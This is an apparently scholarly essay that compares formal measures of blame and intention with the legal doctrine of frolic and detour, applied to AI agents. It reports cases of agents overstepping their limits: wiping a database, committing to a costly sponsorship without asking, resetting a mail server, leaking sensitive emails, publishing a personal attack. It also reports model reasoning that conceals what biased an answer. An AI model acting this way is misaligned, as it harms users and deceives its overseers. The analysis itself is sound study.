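Blameworthiness is much easier to compute than degree of responsibility because it involves no search for contingencies. The computation takes polynomial time in the number of situations and actions. However, the definition can assign almost no blame to any individual when many agents cause an outcome together. If each of many fishermen is justifiably sure that the others will overfish, his own restraint would barely change the chance that the stock collapses, so each has blameworthiness near 0 for the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest scoring the fishermen as a single agent and then dividing the result among them. Friedenberg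 and Halpern later developed this approach.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

An agent that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is, in this sense, fully blameworthy for the one death, even though it acted to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

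The exact test compares the action the agent chose with a reference set of alternatives. It holds a set of outcome variables at the values that the chosen action would have given them, and replaces that action with an alternative. If some alternative is then at least as good for the agent as the chosen action, those variables were reason enough for the chosen action. The agent intends to affect the variables in such a set if no smaller part of the set would have been reason enough. It intends a particular value of those variables if it also thought that value possible and no other value it thought possible would suit it better. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to cure cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because the surgeon thought survival was possible and preferred it.

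In another of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis assigns a utility of 100 to Rufus's death, 0 to Sibella's and −200 to going to jail. Suppose he is certain that the bomb will kill both, and puts the risk of jail at 10%, which lowers his expected utility by 20. In the second row of the table, he instead assigns a utility of 50 to each death.

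| Value of the deaths to Louis | Plants the bomb | No bomb, Rufus dies anyway | No bomb, Sibella dies anyway | No bomb, both die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus 100, Sibella 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rufus 50, Sibella 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With the first preferences, Louis would rather not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. Rufus's death is reason enough by itself, so Louis intends it. Sibella's death is not reason enough by itself, and adding it to Rufus's makes the set of outcomes larger than it needs to be. Her death is therefore a side effect, even though Louis was certain it would happen. His blameworthiness is still 1 for each death.

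With the second preferences, neither death alone is reason enough to plant the bomb, but the two together are, so Louis intends both. The rough version of the definition wrongly implies that he intended neither, because he would still have planted the bomb if it had made no difference to Rufus, and likewise for Sibella.

What an agent intends also depends on the variables in the model. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits a man on the loop. An agent that pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but it intends his death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

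The intention attributed to an agent also depends on the reference set, the alternatives used for comparison. A philanthropist values each school and each clinic at 1. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. He chooses program 1, which is worth 8. If he could have the 5 schools anyway, program 2 would be worth 9, so a comparison with program 2 implies that he intended to support only schools, while a comparison with doing nothing implies that he intended to support both schools and clinics.

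Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard causation, blameworthiness and intention as the components of moral responsibility. They do not combine the three into one score, because they think it is unclear how to weigh blameworthiness and intention together.

### Beckers's conditions for responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives a single verdict without using costs or intentions, which he leaves to a later definition of blame. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame. In his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. He takes an AI system to have control whenever its program runs correctly.

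Beckers bases his causal condition on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event passes if it belongs to a set of actual events that guarantees the outcome but would not guarantee it without that event. Beckers applies the test to each link in a chain of variables. He also requires that at least one alternative to the event would not have caused the outcome by the same route or part of it. Without this requirement, a gunman who holds his fire could count as a cause of a death from someone else's bullet.

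Beckers prefers this definition of cause to Halpern's 2015 definition, partly because of an example from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have killed the victim. Nobody would have fired if the leader had not, so the death depends on him alone, and the 2015 definition counts only him as a cause. Beckers's definition counts every shooter. The same difference would arise if a coordinating agent wiped a database and ordered a helper to wipe it at the same moment. The helper would not be even part of a cause under the 2015 definition.

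His epistemic condition, the one about belief, combines two earlier ideas. Braham and van Hees, in a 2012 article in the philosophy journal *Mind*, require that the agent could have chosen an action with a lower probability of causing the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is above zero if the agent could have made the outcome itself less likely. Beckers's condition holds if, by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative

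- would have made the outcome less likely, or
- would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Beckers puts the probability of the outcome first because of a case with a bomb, two switches and three detonators. If the first assassin turns on switch 1, the bomb explodes whatever the second assassin does. The second thinks there is a 0.6 chance of this. He turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain, but he is a cause of it only if switch 1 stays off, a chance of 0.4. If he had left switch 2 off, the wiring would have made his omission a cause whenever switch 1 was on, a chance of 0.6. Turning on switch 2 minimized his chance of causing the explosion but raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Braham and van Hees's condition, as Beckers formalizes it, clears him of responsibility, which is hard to accept.

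To calculate a degree of responsibility, Beckers takes the alternatives that make the outcome least likely and, among them, one that is least likely to cause it. The degree is

(rise in the chance of the outcome) + α × (rise in the chance of causing it),

where both rises are relative to that alternative, and the second counts as 0 if it is negative. An agent that fails either condition has degree 0. The first term is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness without the cost discount. Beckers leaves the weight α open. The second assassin's degree is 0.4 whatever its value, because his chance of causing the explosion fell.

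### An assassin who makes no difference

Two assassins shoot at the same victim. The first is slightly faster, and his bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. Each assassin was certain that the other would shoot and that the victim would die whatever he himself did.

| Account | First assassin | Second assassin |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | A cause, with blameworthiness 0 | Not a cause, with blameworthiness 0 |
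| Braham and van Hees | Responsible | Responsible |
| Beckers | Responsible | Not responsible |

Braham and van Hees work with a game in which the outcome depends directly on each player's strategy. Their framework does not allow a variable that records whose bullet hit, so it treats the two assassins alike. Beckers is right that the second assassin, whose bullet never touched the victim, is not responsible for the death, though he may deserve blame for trying to kill.

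The disagreement over the first assassin is harder to settle. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible for a killing because each killer was sure the other would act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case from Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a bystander called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Jones was certain of this, their definition gives him a blameworthiness of 0 for the death. They think this result is reasonable, and add that nobody can be so certain in realistic cases.

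That reply helps only a little. If the first assassin is 99% sure that the victim would die anyway, his blameworthiness rises from 0 to 0.01. A member of a well-trained firing squad could justifiably be at least that sure. Beckers's account gives the first assassin a degree of about α in both cases, because if he had held his fire, he would not have caused the death, and the death would have been no more likely.

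Beckers's definition better identifies who must answer for the death. Blameworthiness measures how much the agent could have reduced the chance of the death, and the first assassin could hardly have reduced it. But if blameworthiness were the only test, it would excuse anyone who was confident that somebody else would do the same harm. Beckers's definition also has a gap, because it gives a conscript who would be shot for refusing to fire the same degree of responsibility as a volunteer.

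### A coordinating agent that wants, foresees or overlooks the loss

Both accounts apply to the coordinating agent whose two helpers wiped a company's database. Suppose that it could send the instruction or withhold it, at no cost either way, and that the helpers act only when told. Three versions of the agent send the same message:

- One wants the loss, which is worth 100 to it, and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the helpers will cause it.
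- Another foresees the loss with the same probability but does not care about it. It wants disk space, worth 10, which the helpers will free by deleting old logs.
- A third wants the disk space and thinks there is no chance of a loss. A test run would have shown that the chance was 0.9.

| Version of the agent | Blameworthiness | Intends the loss? | Beckers's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the loss | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 + 0.9α |
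| Foresees it | 0.9 | No | 0.9 + 0.9α |
| Could have known, by its own beliefs | 0 | No | 0 |
| Could have known, by the beliefs it should have had | 0.9 | No | 0.9 + 0.9α |

Only the test for intention distinguishes the agent that wants the loss from the one that foresees it. For the agent that wants the loss, sending the message has an expected value of 90, and withholding it would have the same value if the data were going to be lost anyway. For the agent that foresees the loss, sending is worth 10, but withholding would be worth nothing if the loss alone were guaranteed.

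This second verdict can change with the details of the case and the choice of variables. If wiping the database is what frees the disk space, the agent intends the loss as a means. But if the modeller uses separate variables for the deletion of the files and the loss of the data, the agent intends only the deletion, just as the agent in the trolley loop intends only the hit. A company defending its product would prefer the model with the extra variable.

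Beckers's definition uses the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that could have known but did not is not responsible. If an evaluator substitutes the beliefs the agent should have had, it scores the same as an agent that knew.

The accounts also disagree when another helper is likely to act anyway. Suppose the agent wants the loss, is certain that the first helper will wipe the data if told, and is 99% sure that the second will wipe it regardless. The agent still intends the loss, but its blameworthiness is only 0.01, while Beckers's degree is 0.01 + α.

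### Finding the inputs in a trained model

All these scores came from made-up beliefs and preferences. To score a real AI system, an evaluator would have to supply the following.

| Input | Blameworthiness | Intention | Beckers's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Probabilities | Probabilities | Probabilities |
| Utilities | For the costs of actions | For all outcomes | None |
| Alternatives | Every available action | A reference set | Every available action |
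| Weight that the evaluator sets | N | None | α |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes a lot of computation. They also doubt that maximizing expected utility is always the right decision rule.

Behavior alone often doesn't provide the inputs these definitions need. The three coordinating agents sent the same message for different reasons, and an observer who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its goals can explain the message in several ways. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this problem for language models, whose beliefs and goals are often both uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well an observer can predict an agent in new settings from its past behavior,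 even if a model of the world guides the agent's actions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a system to infer beliefs, desires and goals from an agent's movements, but the training relies on correct answers from a simulator, which aren't available for a deployed agent.

Asking the model works better for beliefs, at least in simple decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, bets and decisions. They then inferred one number per case, read as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted outputs they had held back. For the most capable models, predictions from this number ranked pairs of cases correctly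 about 80–95% of the time. In the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability predicted the held-back outputs over 90% as well, measured above chance. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when an equivalent decision was presented as a bet.

These beliefs can differ between runs of the same model. In two models that Smolin and Wilder tested, the reasoning a run had already written explained about half of the variation in its stated probabilities for a case. An evaluator would therefore need the beliefs of the particular run that sent the instruction, because a fresh copy of the model could answer differently. Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity is also difficult. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that classifiers trained to detect what a model takes to be true may instead track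 how coherent or likely a statement is.

An agent may not act on its beliefs, even when they are accurate. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter model that had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices. Their value model predicted 29% of the agent's moves before the agent reasoned and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four moves. In three cases the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention assumes that an agent's choices follow from its beliefs and utilities, so it would give wrong results for moves like these.

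Utilities are harder to obtain than beliefs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their writing, such as an essay or translation, won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. A separate comparison kept the sponsor's offer the same but urged the model to do well in only some prompts. Judges preferred the work from those prompts 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better. The rankings were coherent, but the test for intention needs utilities that act as motives, and these did not.

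In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found significant incoherence in the rankings of the most capable models they tested, though less when the models had time to reason. Models also don't reliably maximize expected utility. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that models try to calculate expected value when a question's format makes this easy, but they often avoided risk in realistic scenarios.

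Two papers offer ways around some of these problems. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) treats a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs, which lets researchers infer its utilities from its decisions. This method depends on honest answers, and an agent that wanted a loss might have reason to understate the probability it had assigned to it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares the probability of an outcome under an agent's policy with the highest probability achievable, so it doesn't need the agent's beliefs. A probability close to the maximum is evidence of intention, though a random agent might behave the same way by chance.

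None of this work lists the alternative actions to compare. The agent on the grid had four moves, but a coordinating agent can write any message, so somebody has to choose which messages to include. If the list contains only rewordings of the same dangerous instruction, no alternative lowers the chance of the loss, and blameworthiness is 0.

### Using the knowledge an AI ought to have

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) start from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure but attribute particular errors according to what a responsible AI should have known, so they do not need to find out what the AI believed. In their setting, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a human. An error is avoidable if a human working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise.

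The human is responsible for an inevitable error if the AI flagged the case. The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for all the other errors. Qi and her colleagues tested these rules on chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The AI had flagged only 2 of the inevitable errors, so the AI and the designer were responsible for the other 156 errors.

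Flagging would not have prevented the 83 inevitable errors that the AI did not flag, because the stand-in for the doctor would have been wrong too. Someone who knew all the facts would calculate a δ of 0 for these errors. Under the framework, the AI is still responsible for them, on the grounds that an AI should always consider that asking a human might help. This rule is easy to apply because it needs only a record of what the AI flagged and an estimate of what the human would have decided. But it replaces the AI's actual beliefs with a standard that somebody has to choose and defend, and it does not divide responsibility for the 156 errors between the AI and the designer.

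## A cart driver's detour put into a causal model

English law's distinction between an employee acting on his employer's business and acting on his own comes from Joel v Morison, which the Exchequer of Pleas decided in 1834. Joel was crossing Bishopsgate, in the City of London, when a horse and cart driven by Morison's servant knocked him down. The servant's job was to travel between Burton Crescent Mews and Finchley, but he had made a detour to visit a friend. Morison argued that he was not liable because the driver had left his route.

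The judge, Baron Parke, said that a driver who goes out of his way while on his master's business makes the master liable, even if he does so against implied orders. The master is not liable if the driver is on "a frolic of his own" and not on the master's business at all. Morison lost, so the visit to the friend counted as only a detour.

Lawyers still use the words "detour" and "frolic". A delivery driver who takes a longer route to look at a new billboard is on a detour, and one who skips work for a few hours to watch a baseball game is on a frolic. For cases in between, courts consider how long and how far the driver strayed, why, and how foreseeable and usual that was.

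### One score for two collisions

Three variables are enough to compare a collision on the assigned route with one on a private trip:

- S is 1 if the master sends out the cart and 0 if it stays in the yard.
- T is the trip the driver makes: 0 for none, 1 for the assigned route, 2 for a private trip.
- C is 1 if the cart hits a pedestrian and 0 if not.

The context fixes which trip the driver will make if he has the cart, and where he will be careless just as somebody crosses the road. If S is 0, T and C are also 0. For the collision on the assigned route, the actual values of S, T and C are all 1. For the collision on the private trip, S and C are still 1, but T is 2.

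Setting S to 0 prevents either collision, because a cart that stays in the yard can't hit anyone. Sending out the cart is therefore a but-for cause of each, with degree of responsibility 1. Another version of the Halpern-Pearl definition would not change this, since all versions count but-for causes as causes.

The scores can differ, but for a legally irrelevant reason. Suppose the driver's friend would have lent him another cart for the private trip. Keeping Morison's cart in the yard would then not have prevented that collision. If the model has a variable for the friend's offer, the degree of responsibility for sending out the cart falls to 1/2, because one variable must change (the friend refuses) before sending out the cart is decisive again. No court would hold a master liable for a frolic merely because the driver had no other cart to borrow.

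Degree of blame does distinguish the two trips. Using invented figures, suppose that before the cart leaves, the master thinks there is a 0.002 chance of a collision on the assigned route and a 0.001 chance that the driver will go off on a private trip and hit someone. Sending out the cart has degree of responsibility 1 in every situation with a collision and 0 in the rest, so its degree of blame is 0.002 for a collision on the assigned route and 0.001 for one on a private trip.

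| Measure | Collision on the assigned route | Collision on a private trip |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame, from beliefs before the trip | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Degree of blame, from beliefs after the collision | 1 | 1 |
| Master's vicarious liability | The whole loss | Nothing |

The third row uses the master's beliefs after he learns what happened. He then considers only one situation possible, and Halpern notes that in this case an agent's degree of blame equals its degree of responsibility.

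The figures in the second row measure foreseeability, and they are tiny because accidents are rare. If a court awarded damages in proportion to them, the master would owe £2 of a £1,000 loss on the assigned route and £1 of the same loss on a private trip. A cutoff would not work either. One at 0.0015 gives the right answers here, but it would excuse a master whose careful driver had only a 0.0005 chance of a collision on the assigned route. It would also make a master pay for a collision on a private trip if he knew that his driver often wandered off and put the chance of such a collision at 0.004. That master may well be liable for his own carelessness in letting such a driver have the cart, but that is a separate ground from vicarious liability.

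### Whose purpose the driver served

Parke's distinction depends on the driver's purpose, which neither score represents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention does represent purpose, because it identifies the outcomes that were reason enough for an agent's choice. It agrees with the law in the clear cases. A driver who takes the goods straight to Finchley intends the delivery, and one who takes an empty cart to see a friend intends only the visit.

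Joel's case was harder, because the driver was making a delivery and visiting a friend on the same trip. Suppose the delivery is worth 5 to him, the visit is worth 3, and the extra miles reduce the total by 1. Visiting his friend on the way to Finchley is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. The definition compares this with what an alternative would be worth if some of the outcomes were going to happen anyway.

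| Outcome that would happen anyway | Value of driving straight to Finchley | Value of staying in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| The visit | 8 | 3 |
| The delivery | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

An outcome is reason enough for the driver's choice if it brings the alternative up to at least 7. If the alternative is driving straight to Finchley, the visit alone is reason enough, so the driver intended only the visit. If the alternative is staying in the yard, it takes both the visit and the delivery, so he intended both. He was therefore on a frolic by the first comparison and on his master's business by the second. Parke's wording fits the second, since a driver who is carrying the goods is at least partly on his master's business. But the definition doesn't specify which comparison a court should use, and that choice more or less decides the case.

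Courts have also held employers liable for acts that served no purpose of theirs. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) discusses two examples. In the American case Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States (1968), a seaman turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no business reason, and his ship fell against the dock. Seamen regularly crossed the dock drunk, and the court considered such damage a characteristic risk of running a ship. In Bazley v Curry, the Supreme Court of Canada held a care facility liable for an employee's sexual assaults on children in its care. The assaults defeated the facility's purpose, but the job had given the employee a special opportunity to commit them. A test based only on the employee's intention would have cleared both employers.

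### Ranking what is normal

Halpern also describes a ranking of worlds that he and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock added to causal models. A world is one complete assignment of values to the variables. The modeller ranks worlds by how normal they are, and may leave some pairs unranked. An event then counts as a cause only if the world that shows the outcome depends on it is at least as normal as the actual world.

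One of Halpern's examples is a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a patient called Billy. Any of them could have cured him, so without a ranking of worlds by how normal they are, all 100 omissions are causes of his illness. Normally, the doctor assigned to a patient treats him and the others don't. A world in which Billy's doctor treats him is therefore more normal than what happened, but a world in which another doctor treats him is not, so only his doctor's omission is a cause.

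Rankings look promising for frolics because they can also represent what lawyers call an intervening cause. Like a frolic, an intervening cause is a later act by somebody else that ends an earlier party's liability. For example, Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The fire depends on the spill whether Bob was careless or malicious, but the law counts the spill as a cause only if he was careless. Halpern reports that a model with a ranking can reproduce this difference.

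The cart turns out to be different. Let a be the world with the collision on the assigned route, f the world with the collision on the private trip, and h the world in which the cart stays in the yard and nothing happens. In both cases, h is the world that shows the collision's dependence on sending out the cart. Write x ≥ y for "x is at least as normal as y". To match the law, the ranking would have to make sending out the cart a cause of the collision in a but not in f:

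- h ≥ a must hold.
- h ≥ f must not hold.

Most people would add that a ≥ f, because drivers normally keep to their route. But normality rankings are transitive, so h ≥ a and a ≥ f imply h ≥ f, which must not hold. A ranking can therefore match the law only if it does not treat keeping to the route as at least as normal as straying from it. The more abnormal the frolic is, the more easily the idle cart counts as a normal alternative to it, and so the more firmly the master's decision counts as a cause.

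Halpern and Hitchcock also have a graded version, which counts one cause as better than another if removing it leads to a more normal world. If an uneventful working day is more normal than a day with the cart idle, then in both collisions something the driver did, whether driving carelessly or straying, is a better cause than the master's decision. This is a sensible way to rank the causes, but it doesn't help here, because vicarious liability makes the master pay even when the driver is the obvious culprit.

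A modeller could get the legal answer by adding a variable for whether the driver was on his master's business and ranking the worlds by it, but that would build the answer into the model. Halpern makes the same objection to adding a variable to the rock-throwing story for whether the bottle broke "as a result of" a particular person's rock, which he writes "borders on cheating".

A ranking also needs a source of norms. Halpern lists how often things happen, moral rules and agreed conventions, and adds that the law supplies norms through legislation, contracts and the standard of the reasonable person. For example, if a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, a court could judge it a cause of the death if it was weaker than the legal standard, but would attribute the death to the circumstances of the crash if the belt had met the standard. These sources can conflict. If every carter in London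 stopped to see friends, Morison's driver did something usual that his employer had forbidden. Halpern concedes that modellers may have too much freedom, since they can make any causal claim false by ranking what actually happened above every alternative. He replies that research on how people judge causes limits the plausible rankings. Even so, somebody has to decide whether custom or the employer's orders set the norm for a driver's route, and the two sides in a disputed case will disagree about it.

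### Chockler and Halpern's comparison with tort law

Chockler and Halpern point out differences between their scores and American tort law. They suppose that the bottle in the rock-throwing story belongs to Ned and is worth $100. Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit it together, and either rock alone would have broken it, so each thrower has degree of responsibility 1/2. Under a standard principle of tort law, however, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under another, joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money, rather than the $50 that her score might suggest.

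These principles protect the victim. If the scores set what each wrongdoer owed, Ned would bear half the loss whenever Billy could not pay. If ten people threw at once and only one could pay, each would have degree 1/10, and that one would owe Ned $10. The scores could still help afterwards, when the wrongdoers divide the loss among themselves. If it took two rocks to break the bottle, Suzy and Billy would both have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern ask whether the law should treat that case differently, but do not answer.

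The other comparison uses an example from *Causation in the Law*, a standard work by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest, which catches fire. The fire is about to go out when someone else deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the person who poured the oil caused the forest fire, whatever the smoker intended.

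In a structural model, whether the cigarette caused the forest fire depends on what the person with the oil would otherwise have done. The cigarette is not a cause if that person would have started a fire anyway, but it is a cause along with the oil if the sight of the small fire prompted the act. Chockler and Halpern give the cigarette a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in that second case. Their formula seems to give 1, because without the cigarette there would have been no oil and no forest fire. They add that the smoker's degree of blame may be quite low.

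They regard these distinctions as relevant to legal reasoning, and that may be right, but Hart and Honoré's rule depends on the second act being deliberate, not on what would have happened without the first. Parke's rule likewise depends on what kind of trip the driver was making. Both rules concern the character of an act, and two acts of different character can occupy the same place in the equations.

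### Wright's NESS test

Beckers based his definition of cause on Wright's NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), a legal test of causation that goes further than but-for. The NESS test easily handles cases with two sufficient causes. If a match and a lightning strike could each have burned down the forest by itself, both are causes.

Halpern's main objection is that the test never defines "sufficient". He uses one of Wright's own examples, in which Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. David's shot, not Claire's poison, should count as the cause of death. Yet the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, and the drinking alone is not, so the poisoning passes the test.

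Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters but doubts that it changes which conditions are sufficient for her death. If Claire poisons the tea and Pamela drinks it, Pamela ends up dead, either from the poison or because something else killed her first. And if the set of conditions has to be longer, it is unclear what else it should include, perhaps that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

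A structural model settles such questions by listing its variables and equations. If the model includes a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, the shot is a cause and the poisoning is not, for the same reasons that Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Halpern argues that any formal definition of sufficiency will need some of these formal tools, and Beckers later used them to build such a definition. Billy is in the same position as Claire, so Wright's verdict on the tea also casts doubt on a guess by Chockler and Halpern that standard legal practice would probably hold Billy partly responsible for the bottle even if Suzy's rock hit first.

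Making the variables explicit can expose a disagreement that a verbal description obscures. In another of Wright's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. Whether the 13 units are a cause under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition depends on what the other defendant could have done. If that defendant had only an on-off switch, they could discharge either 0 or 15 units, and the 13 units make no difference in either case. If they had a valve, they could also have discharged 4 units, which would cause injury only when combined with the 13. Halpern finds the same ambiguity in the NESS test.

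The causal tests give the same result for a detour and a frolic. In both cases, sending out the cart, the driver's carelessness and Joel's presence in the road were together sufficient for the accident, and sending out the cart was a necessary element of that set. The lawyers' causal test therefore agrees with the computer scientists' definitions that Morison helped cause the accident. A court that excuses the master for a frolic is not denying that he did.

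### What courts can use a causal model for

Defenders of the formal approach can reply that courts need causal findings as well as findings about the scope of employment. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and negligence is a wrong only if it caused damage. Joel therefore still had to show that the driver's carelessness had injured him. If two carts had been racing down Bishopsgate, he would have had to show which one hit him, or that both did. Structural models handle such cases well, whereas the but-for test handles them badly.

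The second part of the reply is that a formal account makes its assumptions explicit. Halpern illustrates this with a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a single-car crash. Most people blame the drinking, but a road engineer may look at the sharp curve, a politician at the legal drinking age, and a psychologist at the driver's recent breakup. Each can build a model that treats one of these factors as a possible cause and the others as background. They can then see that they agree on what happened and disagree only about which factors to treat as background.

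The calculation for Morison's driver is useful even for questions of scope. It suggests that two judges who disagree about a mixed errand may be comparing it with different alternatives, one with the direct route and the other with no trip at all. If judges had to state their comparison, it would be easier to check whether they were consistent from one case to the next. The calculation would explain their judgment but not replace it, because they would still have to justify the comparison.

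### Drawing the line for AI agents

Legal scholars who apply this doctrine to AI have mostly tried to redescribe its scope, without using causal scores. Huberman proposes that whoever deploys an autonomous machine should be vicariously liable for wrongful harm it causes within the "scope of deployment", which is set by the machine's task. The deployer is liable if the harm belongs to the characteristic risk of using the machine for that task, even if nobody authorized or wanted what it did. David Vladeck had warned that the relationship between principal and agent may break down once a machine chooses its own course of action. Huberman answers by citing Bushey and Bazley, where the employers were liable for conduct they had not chosen.

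In Huberman's main example, the deployer of a self-driving car is liable for its driving errors. The deployer may not be liable if the car, experimenting with energy efficiency, starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery and kills someone with carbon monoxide. Deploying the car raised the chance of this death, so a measure of increased risk would be above zero. The death falls outside the scope because the task is described as driving. If the task were "operating a car", which includes keeping it charged, the same death could fall inside. Huberman admits that the scope is hard to define precisely with so little experience of such machines, and leaves open whether the deployer is the user or the company that supplied the machine.

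A framework from 2026 comes closer to a test that a program could run. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the law of frolic and detour to agents that drift away from the task their user set. The evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls, intermediate steps and approvals. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Did a human set an overall objective?
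- Did the agent's declared subgoals and tool calls form a chain from that objective to the step, each a means to the next?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affected other people, without asking for confirmation?

If there is an objective and a chain, the agent chose an unauthorized means to an authorized end. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If there is no chain, or the agent adopted an unapproved final aim, it was on a frolic. The user's vicarious liability then ends, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design because the developer built a system that could abandon its task without checking with anyone.

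In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao does not consider this a frolic, because the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal. But a general request for access did not authorize such a payment, and the developer may be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation.

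Yao's main example of a frolic is less convincing. A companion chatbot drifts over many conversations into encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm. Yao concludes that the user's liability ends completely, but the user is the victim and had no liability to begin with. A better parallel to Joel is an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and had not reviewed the post. Yao treats writing the attack as drifting towards a frolic, and publishing it as a question about how the system was designed. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. Applying the four questions therefore still means weighing the circumstances, even though this is the case that most needs a rule.

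Asking whether a chain of subgoals links the instruction to the deletion distinguishes the two versions of the database story, which have identical causal equations. The chain exists when helpers wipe the database to free up disk space, but not when they are tidying documentation and wipe it for an unrelated purpose. The two proposals still disagree about who is liable. Under Huberman's, the deployer, who may be the user, would probably be liable for the first wipe because data loss is an obvious risk of clearing disk space. Under Yao's, a user who asked only for more space would generally not be liable for either wipe.

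The chain is only as reliable as the log, because the declared subgoals are the agent's own account of what it was doing, which can be wrong. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's written reasoning gave a plausible rationale but never mentioned the feature that had biased its answer. Yao acknowledges that the company most likely to be liable also controls the log, and proposes that courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of defective design. Yao also expects these records to become more complicated when agents delegate to one another.

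Cheong and colleagues doubt that employer liability fits AI agents. Courts decide whether an act is within the scope of a job partly by asking whether the employee was serving personal purposes and which human failings the job makes foreseeable. Drunkenness, for example, can be within the scope of a seaman's employment but not a truck driver's. An AI agent does not get drunk or tired, and it has no personal purposes to serve. It also has no single employer, because the companies that train the model, host it and build the application all shape what it does, as does the user. It is often hard to trace a harm to any one of them.

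This objection works well against a test of personal motive but is weaker against Huberman's test, which concerns the risks of the task rather than the machine's reasons. AI agents have characteristic failings, even if they are not human ones. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Other agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone who was not their owner called the request urgent. With enough records of this kind, courts could learn which failures go with which tasks, much as they know what to expect of sailors. It is still difficult to identify the employer, and Cheong and colleagues suggest that legislation should divide the duties among the companies involved. They keep one idea from employer liability, that whoever can best manage a risk should answer for it.

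### The law in California and England

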